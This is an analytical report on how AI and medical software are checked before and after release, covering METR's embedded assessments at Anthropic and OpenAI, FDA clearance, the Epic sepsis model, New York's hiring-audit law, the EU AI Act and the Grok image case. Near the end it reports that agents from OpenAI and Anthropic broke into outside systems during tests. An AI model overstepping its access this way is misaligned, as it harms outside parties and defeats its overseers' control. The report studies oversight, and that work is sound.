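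METR also saw examples withheld from the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR had seen only the public version, much as an ethics board sees only the application, it might have rated the monitoring more highly.

### Assessors inside the companies

Five days before METR's review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, who work inside a large bank and follow its business daily. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

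This third design, continuous inspection, is not tied to a release date. An inspector present during development could ask how a test environment is sealed before anyone puts an agent in it. She could also notice changes in the company's habits that would not appear in any file prepared for a reviewer.

| | US framework | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they look | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Throughout development and use | Ongoing, within an agreed scope |
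| Access | The model itself | Similar to an employee's | Set by each agreement |
| Power to block a release | None under the order | None announced | None announced |
| Publication | None required | Independent reports; Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions | Independent reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR has less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. METR can only publish, so its influence depends on whether customers, journalists and governments act on what it writes. The companies also decide whom to admit, and could presumably end access when an agreement expires. Assessors who want to keep their access therefore have some reason to be tactful, as do commercial ethics boards.

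The companies have a right to redact, and even a narrow redaction can remove the most important evidence. The examples withheld in METR's review, for instance, changed METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Assessors could guard against this by saying, whenever a company removes something, whether the removed material would have made their conclusion more or less favorable. Delays raise a similar problem at OpenAI, since a warning about a model is much less useful if it appears after the launch.

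Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited publication rights than METR. METR now works inside both companies, which should help it notice when one is less careful than the other, though confidentiality may prevent it from saying so. Relying on the same few organizations also means a blind spot at METR would affect the oversight of two leading developers.

### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

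On November 30 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse filters, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. This is a self-imposed form of prior review. Unlike OpenAI in its decision about the flattering update, Anthropic stated its condition publicly before it had a finished model to sell, so backing down would be more embarrassing.

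Amodei also announced two measures that apply before release. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Still, a pause before internal use addresses a period in which agents have already done harm and which the executive order largely does not cover.

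The training delay may have little benefit. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped. But a delay can also be worthwhile if it lets Anthropic fix its security before a more capable model exists, which the forecast does not measure.

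The pause covers general release, so it seems to allow limited access like Claude Mythos had in April. The pause's main weakness is that Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. If the company published a target, such as the share of known attacks the filters must block, METR could check the result and report it before the next launch.

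## Medical AI: approval first, monitoring later

Unlike Anthropic with its misuse filters, a drug company can't decide for itself that a product is ready. It has to convince the FDA, which can keep the product off the US market. The agency also tracks products after allowing them onto the market, so medicine has long experience of using both checks together. Most medical AI gets much lighter checks than drugs do, and some has reached patients without any regulator's review.

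### What drug trials can detect

Companies usually test a new drug on people in three stages. A few dozen volunteers take it first, mainly to reveal obvious dangers. A few hundred patients then help researchers choose a dose. In the last and largest trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug, a placebo or an existing treatment. These trials are good at showing whether a drug works and at finding side effects that are common and appear quickly.

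Clinical trials are much worse at finding harms that are rare or slow to appear. For drugs that people take for long periods, international guidelines suggest testing about 1,500 people when the illness isn't life-threatening. Of these, 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. By the 3/n rule used earlier for chatbot test conversations, seeing no liver failure in 1,500 patients rules out only rates above 1 in 500. For a harm that takes a year to appear, seeing no cases in 100 patients rules out only rates above 3%. Trials also tend to leave out people who are very old or take several other medicines, although doctors may later prescribe the drug to them.

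### Vioxx and the Sentinel system

A side effect is especially hard to recognize when it is a common illness, because the patient might have had it anyway. The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis, in May 1999, after trials in about 5,000 people. A larger trial published in 2000 found heart attacks in 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that the rates differed because naproxen protected the heart. The FDA added the finding to the label in 2002, but it had no general power to order a new trial of a drug already on sale.

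Vioxx's cardiovascular risk showed up in a trial that Merck was running to see whether the drug prevented growths in the colon. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes or similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

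A standard formula shows why the trials before approval were unlikely to settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug multiplies a risk by r, a trial with two equal groups needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln r)² events

For Vioxx, r was 1.92, so the trial needed about 74 events, which would take about 6,500 patient-years at the rates above. Following 5,000 people for three months would have provided 1,250 patient-years. Requiring all 6,500 before approval would have delayed every painkiller of this kind by years, including any safe ones.

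Monitoring can supply far more data than testing before approval. A million people taking a drug add 6,500 patient-years in two and a half days. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would search existing health records for signs of harm, and gave the agency the power to demand new studies of drugs already on sale. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and went into full operation in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format, run the FDA's queries on them and send back totals, so the agency can study millions of patients without holding their files.

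Sentinel can also show that an alarm is false. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot system compared new dabigatran users with people starting warfarin, the older drug, and found that the dabigatran users bled no more often. Doctors may have been quicker to report bleeding from an unfamiliar drug. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and healthier patients may have received dabigatran.

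Sentinel is of limited use for AI, because an insurance claim rarely records which software read a scan or what it concluded.

### How often approved drugs later have problems

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Nicholas Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new warning of the most serious kind or a public safety notice from the agency. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

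Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the FDA had made few false approvals in the strict sense. But nearly a third of the drugs carried a serious risk that doctors didn't fully know about when they began prescribing them. Events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which can be based on early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumor. Some of these drugs treat very sick patients, so the faster route may not fully explain the difference. All of the drugs had been tested in human trials, but most AI devices have not been.

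### Clearance by similarity

Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the US market by a route called 510(k). The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, meaning that it has the same intended use and any differences in technology raise no new questions of safety. The maker doesn't have to show that patients do better. New kinds of device go through a more demanding process called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need an approval closer to a drug's.

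UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, shows how broadly the FDA can interpret similarity between products. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by typing or talking, and the app tells them how much insulin to take under a plan their doctor set. Its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, the language model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

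The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate with a keypad. It submitted tests of the software, its security and how well people could use it. The clearance document has one sentence on trials in patients: "No clinical testing was performed" (FDA, 2025). The agency received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the app 85 days later, under a regulation written for calculators that predict lung function.

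Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, traces UpDoc to a randomized trial at Stanford that tested a voice assistant for insulin on patients. But the FDA didn't need a trial of UpDoc itself to clear it.

Each cleared device can become the comparison for the next, so a whole series of devices can be cleared with the same lack of evidence. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* documents how rare outcome testing is. An algorithm that finds a tumor on a scan may well help the patient, but finding more tumors can also lead to needless surgery, and only a study of patients can show which happens more.

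### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices against the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events affecting 60 devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the 510(k) route.

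The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, not even on old patient records. They were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Their products may also be in more hospitals, where more people are likely to notice a fault.

A later study suggests that the link between recalls and missing evidence is weaker. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

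| Type of device | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with equipment | 239 | 12.1% |

Whether a device included equipment mattered more for recalls than whether it had a clinical study. After adjusting for this and other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall in its first year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7% chance if it had one. The uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the gap between them. With so few recalls, a real effect could easily go undetected.

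The most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. A test on stored scans can't show that a busy nurse misreads the display, so validation before clearance would have to include real users to catch such faults. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company can fix a fault through an ordinary software update without a recall, and a device that does no good isn't recalled if nobody complains about it.

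### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, built a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic did not seek FDA clearance for the model. At the time, the line between medical devices and software that merely supports a doctor's decision was unclear.

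In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues independently tested Epic's sepsis model on records from 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They counted an alert whenever the model's score reached a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
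| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. When comparing a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Only 183 alerts were for patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly, the cases where a warning is most useful.

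Epic answered that hospitals could adjust the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more cases, but staff already had to check 18% of all stays. One hospital can't represent hundreds, but Michigan's result was far enough below Epic's figures to show that those figures did not hold everywhere.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The same year, the FDA said in guidance that software that raises an alarm for sepsis is a medical device. In 2024 it authorized a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, through the De Novo process. In another Michigan study, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested Epic's model at different stages of a patient's stay. It did well over the whole stay, but its accuracy fell to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood test for infection. Much of its apparent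 skill may have come from signs in the data that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Clearance might not have prevented this, because Epic's own validation figures looked good. An independent test at a hospital that had not supplied the training data would probably have prevented it. The test could have used existing records, as Wong and colleagues did, without putting patients at risk.

### When performance drifts

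A model can get worse without anyone changing it. This performance drift happens when the patients, equipment or staff habits no longer match the data the model learned from. When Covid-19 arrived in the spring of 2020, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% at 24 US hospitals using Epic's model, while their number of patients fell by 35%. Covid, like sepsis, causes fever and fast breathing. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April because its staff were getting too many.

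Products built on language models can drift in more ways. The company that supplies the language model may update it without the device maker asking. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them Google employees, point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that people also change how they write to a model as they gain experience with it. They consider user complaints alone insufficient for monitoring.

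Checking a random sample is more reliable than waiting for complaints. Suppose an insulin app normally transcribes 1% of spoken blood sugar readings incorrectly. If clinicians compared about 1,000 recordings with the app's transcripts, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate to 2%. Patients might never report these errors because they would not know the app had recorded the wrong number.

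### Approving updates in advance

Makers often want to change software after clearance, but a change that could significantly affect safety ordinarily needs a new application. A predetermined change control plan avoids this. The maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make and which tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

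UpDoc's plan covers five kinds of change: default settings, new insulins beyond the 14 the company supports, more options within the existing dosing logic, screen design, and other ways to enter data.

1. UpDoc checks that the new insulin works with the existing dosing logic. If it needs a different calculation, the plan does not cover it, and the company must consider whether to file a new application.
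2. Staff analyze the risks, such as a patient confusing two strengths of the same insulin, and enter the drug's details in the software.
3. They run the tests in the plan. One test might require the app's dose to match a pharmacist's in all of 500 invented patient histories.
4. If a single dose is wrong, the update can't go out. If they all match, UpDoc releases it gradually and describes the change in the instructions for use.

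The FDA does not review the update itself. Federal law requires the company to submit a new application before releasing a change that goes beyond the plan and significantly affects safety. For routine updates, this arrangement is good for both sides. The company avoids another wait, which was 85 days the first time, and the agency sets the standard before anyone has a finished update to defend.

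The plan is less clear about the new part of UpDoc, the language model. None of the plan's five categories plainly covers replacing the model, and the FDA's public summary never mentions a language model. Innolitics says the main risk is that the model passes the wrong facts to the calculator. If a patient says her blood sugar is 62 and the app records 162, a calculator working exactly as designed could raise her insulin dose when her sugar is already too low.

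A plan of this kind also assumes that performance changes only when the maker changes something. It requires tests before each update, but UpDoc's public summary describes no routine check on how well the app works in use. The company must still report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA and investigate faults it learns about. Neither duty would have revealed the drift in Epic's model until someone complained.

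### What the FDA has said about monitoring

On September 30, 2025, the FDA invited comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in use, including where the data should come from and what should trigger a new assessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

A discussion paper on devices built on generative AI, which produces text or images, followed on August 18, 2026. Under its proposal, a product's risk would depend on how independently it acts and how harmful a wrong answer could be. Advice on adjusting insulin would rank as high risk even though it is only information. Before release, the maker would test the product on standard medical tasks, then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. One option is to run the product in a hospital with its answers hidden from staff, which would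 have been a good way to test Epic's model.

After release, the maker might repeat the original tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for drift. The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz, a device specialist at a law firm, notes that the agency has offered this trade in earlier guidance but been reluctant to make it in practice. She also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

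None of this is binding yet. FDA presents *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* as a basis for discussion and doesn't propose any change of policy in it. The comment period closed on October 19 with more than 500 submissions and little agreement among them, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### Delay, large firms and missing evidence

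Companies object that approval is slow and that only large firms can afford it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues that the cost of evidence can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and that a study before launch tests one version of a product on one group of patients. It proposes shifting most of the effort to monitoring, which a consultancy like Innolitics could profit from. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay patients' access and discourage investment.

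The objection is strong for drugs, where trials take years and cost far more than most small companies have, but weaker for AI devices. UpDoc had raised $18 million by June 2026, a small sum in this industry, and got its clearance in under three months, although preparing the application took longer. Privately held companies make almost half of the devices that Lee and colleagues counted. However, the 510(k) route favors products that resemble existing ones, so a small firm with a truly new device may find clearance harder to get than one improving on an existing device.

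Defenders of approval reply that it produces evidence nobody would otherwise gather. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little to gain from a trial that might show it doesn't work, and patients have little reason to accept a placebo when they can get the drug from their doctor. The Epic model supports this argument, since hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone published a large independent test. But the argument justifies review only if regulators demand the evidence. The FDA asks drug makers for it but mostly doesn't ask makers of AI devices, so those makers bear some of the burden of approval and patients get little of the evidence it is supposed to produce.

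Companies don't always deliver the evidence they promise in exchange for early approval. Drugs with accelerated approval must undergo further trials to confirm that they work. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found 104 approvals with such trials unfinished, and 35 of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. A company that failed to monitor its product would then lose its market, whereas it loses nothing under an open-ended clearance. Patients who depend on the product could also lose access to it, so the FDA would need to set an early deadline and enforce it before the device became hard to replace.

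## Audits and reports after release: New York's hiring law and the European Union's rules

Since July 2023, New York City has had a rule for hiring software similar to one suggested for medical devices, whose clearance would expire unless the maker kept supplying evidence. Under Local Law 144, an employer must stop using certain tools to screen applicants if more than a year has passed since an independent auditor tested them for bias. The European Union (EU) has a broader law that combines an assessment before sale with monitoring and incident reports afterward, although many of its requirements don't apply yet. Both laws depend on someone being able to tell whether a company has complied, which outsiders mostly can't do in New York.

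### A yearly audit that can't stop anything

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The auditor must test whether the tool disadvantages people because of their race, ethnicity or sex. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

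The law resembles prior review in that an employer needs an audit before it first uses a tool, but no audit result can block the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require employers to do anything in particular if an audit suggests bias. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but someone has to bring a case under them.

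The audit is also narrow. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that the first federal settlement over bias in algorithmic hiring, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected all older applicants. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to look at age, so such a system could pass its audit every year.

### How to calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

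impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the software picks 100 of the men and 57 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 50% for men and 38% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.38 ÷ 0.50, or 0.76. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a customary sign that someone should investigate further, but Local Law 144 has no such threshold.

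Auditors must also calculate the ratio for combinations of race and sex. The table shows four of the 14 combinations in an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
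| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

An audit of the same applicants by sex alone would give women a ratio of 0.98 and reveal almost none of this. But ratios for small groups are unreliable. Selecting one more Native American woman would have raised that group's ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate.

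When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. In the city's example of a tool that rates "culture fit", Asian women, of whom there are only 12, have an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144.

The median can also be the wrong cutoff to measure, because many employers interview only the applicants with the highest scores. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, and the impact ratio at the median is 0.85. Among the top 5% of all applicants, the ratio would be about 0.66. An employer who interviews only those applicants would have a serious disparity, but the audit would show only the modest one at the median.

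The rules leave other choices to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they don't specify whether the audit covers only the software or the whole hiring decision, or what access the auditor should have to the algorithm. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can directly examine the vendor's training data or how its model works. The vendor isn't responsible for the audit, because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere.

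### Why silence can't be told from compliance

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. The city's rule defines this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other single factor, or using it to overrule another conclusion. The employer decides whether any of these applies. Two companies could lease identical software, and the one that says it weighs the score equally with an interview would need no audit.

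For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may have no such software, or may have decided that its software isn't covered. It may also have received a bad result and hidden it. The study calls this "null compliance" because researchers can count only the employers that comply. If only 18 of the 391 employers used covered tools, all of them complied, but if 200 did, the compliance rate was only 9%.

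Employers have a reason not to publish audit results, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue. One violation that lasted all year could cost up to $547,500, though the law doesn't say whether each applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, so an employer that expects a bad result may be better off risking the fine.

This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may not have published them. More audits have appeared since. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, though this larger count still doesn't show how many audits are missing.

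The law's supporters expected job seekers to use the information to avoid biased employers. Consumer Reports, whose staff worked on the 2024 study, says in *New Research* that applicants can't be expected to find the notices and audits or use them. An applicant who needs work may also have little choice about where to apply.

The city could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring every employer above a certain size to file, each year, either an audit or a signed declaration that it uses no covered tool. Anyone could then see who had failed to file. The department could check a random sample of the declarations. If it found no false ones among 60, fewer than 5% of all declarations would probably be false, by the same 3/n rule that applies to test conversations with a chatbot.

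### The comptroller's audit of the auditors' regulator

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 through June 2025. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring software, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. Timko and Schmidt, two consultants at a firm that sells help with these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

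Even a caller who reached the right office would have had difficulty complaining, because the department asks in its guidance for the name and type of the tool in every complaint. Applicants who never received the required notice have the best reason to complain, but they would usually not know the tool's name or type.

The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and where the company had posted the results. Several of these may have been at the same company, but the difference is still too large to be a matter of opinion. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

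All 32 companies had been chosen because they had posted audits, so the department examined only employers that had at least tried to comply. It told the comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. But the department waited for complaints and seldom received them, so it would have seen no such evidence even if violations were widespread.

The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Those were probably the two most important recommendations, because better handling of complaints doesn't help applicants who can't tell that software rejected them.

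Sources disagree about whether the department has the power to search for violations. *Null Compliance* says the law gives it no proactive power to investigate, while Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller considered proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. The comptroller's reading is more plausible. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, says the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it discusses that power mainly in connection with consumer protection.

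Enforcement may now become stricter. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), became the department's commissioner in early 2026. The department has since gained money, staff and a research division, and WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. In a speech that fall, Levine stressed enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. These steps still leave employers free to decide whether their tools are covered.

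Since January 1, 2026, Illinois's Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice, according to an overview by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). This makes the discriminatory outcome illegal instead of only requiring a report on it. But applicants still have to discover the discrimination, and an audit would help them do that.

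### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on AI developers, which New York City could not easily regulate. It treats certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and some police work. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the developer must complete a conformity assessment showing, for example, that it manages risks, uses suitable data, keeps technical records and lets people oversee the system.

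The EU sets standards for hiring software but lets the maker assess whether its own product meets them. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and products that already needed outside certification. New York requires an independent auditor for hiring tools but sets no standard the tools must meet. A regulator could combine the two approaches by having an outside auditor check hiring tools against a published standard, which neither New York nor the EU requires.

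Once a high-risk system is on sale, its maker has two further duties. Article 72 requires the maker to monitor the system and keep documentation up to date. Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and violations of fundamental rights. The maker generally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread violation or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

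The deadline for reporting starts to run only when the maker learns what happened. A hospital will probably notice if software contributes to a patient's death, but a company may never learn that its hiring tool rejects too many qualified women unless it or its customers calculate a measure like the impact ratio.

In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

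| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of companies that make general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that already need safety certification | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

In practice, the monitoring and reporting duties are also delayed, because they apply only to systems that the act classes as high-risk. Nobody can yet say how well these duties work.

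The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company doesn't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can check afterward whether they did.

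### Grok and the duty to assess risks before launch

The case of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, shows how a duty to check before launch can end up being enforced afterward. It falls under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess serious risks before launching a new feature that is likely to have a critical effect on them. As with AI models, the platform doesn't need anyone's approval to launch the feature.

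Around the start of 2026, people used Grok's image tools to alter photographs of real women and children so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. X restricted the tools in January after protests in many countries. On January 26 the European Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act. The act sets no deadline for such investigations.

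X could have found the problem in a few minutes before launch by asking Grok to undress the person in an ordinary photograph, and could then have blocked such requests. By the time the Commission acted, people had copied and shared the images, and a fine cannot remove them from circulation. A reviewer with the power to block the launch would have helped the victims much more than an investigation can.

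The Commission has an advantage over New York's regulators because it designates very large platforms by name, so X can't claim that it has no duty to assess risks. X must also be able to produce its assessment. The absence of a report from before the launch would be evidence of a violation, whereas a missing audit in New York may not be. But checking that a report exists is easier than judging whether it was good enough, and a company could pass the first test with a document that barely mentions the obvious danger.

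### Investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission may soon use its new powers over general-purpose models. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after the companies' agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

The timing of those break-ins could cause a legal difficulty. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers believe the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing. If they are right, a company could have to give the Commission a careful account of a model it sells but not of the same model while its staff are testing it. The Commission could reply that the act also requires makers of the most capable models to address serious risks from developing them as well as from selling them. Courts may have to decide which provision prevails.

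In the United States, the FTC is investigating the two companies under a much older power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported that the agency confirmed in mid-October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both in an inquiry begun that summer. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

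Unlike voluntary US testing before release, subpoenas let the FTC demand records a company would prefer to keep private. But the agency has to know what to ask for, and it usually learns that from news reports, complaints or the company's own disclosures. A deception case also requires a misleading claim, so a company that promises little about safety is harder to accuse of deception, although the FTC can still argue that the company's conduct was unfair.

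Both inquiries could discourage openness if companies conclude that disclosing an incident mainly attracts investigators. A legal duty to report reduces this problem because companies can then also be penalized for staying silent. Leniency for prompt reports, as in the US aviation program for pilots, would strengthen the incentive to report.

### Who notices when AI fails

A company that has a duty to report problems can report only those it knows about. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in a public database of AI failures. The organization's own monitoring detected the problem in only 24 of them (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456.

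The real share that companies detect is almost certainly higher, because faults that staff find and fix quietly seldom reach a public database. The figure is better evidence about incidents that become public, and outsiders clearly detect most of those.

The researchers also compared each incident with legal duties by using software to search the published reports for keywords. In 77% of incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires, and in 83% of the incidents that seemed serious enough to report to the authorities, they found no evidence of a report. They describe these incidents as non-compliant, but caution that their coding is not a legal judgment. The AI Act didn't exist when many of the incidents occurred, and its duties for high-risk systems still don't apply. News articles may also omit monitoring that took place. The researchers therefore face the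 same difficulty as the students in New York, who couldn't tell whether a missing audit had been required.

Its most striking result is that 87.5% of the incidents detected internally met the monitoring duty at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that internal monitoring may be the most effective single improvement a company can make. This comparison can't show whether they are right, because they used the way an incident was detected as one sign of monitoring. Incidents that a company found itself were therefore likely to meet the duty almost by definition.

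Of the incidents, 57.5% led to some kind of recall, suspension or withdrawal, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. Publicity can evidently get a product changed even without a specific legal duty, at least when the failure is dramatic enough to be reported. As Raman and colleagues note, published audits have also occasionally led companies to change their systems, but nothing guarantees that they will.

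### Turning complaints into evidence

People who experience a fault often can't tell whether it is part of a pattern. A rejected applicant knows only that she didn't get the job. Existing incident databases don't help much, because they mostly collect separate news events about many different systems.

The reporting system that Dai and colleagues propose would instead collect experiences with a single product. Their model is the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Anyone can send in a report, and officials compare how often a problem appears with how often it would be expected anyway. Heart inflammation, for example, was often reported after Covid-19 vaccination. A signal like this leads to further research, because a report doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the illness.

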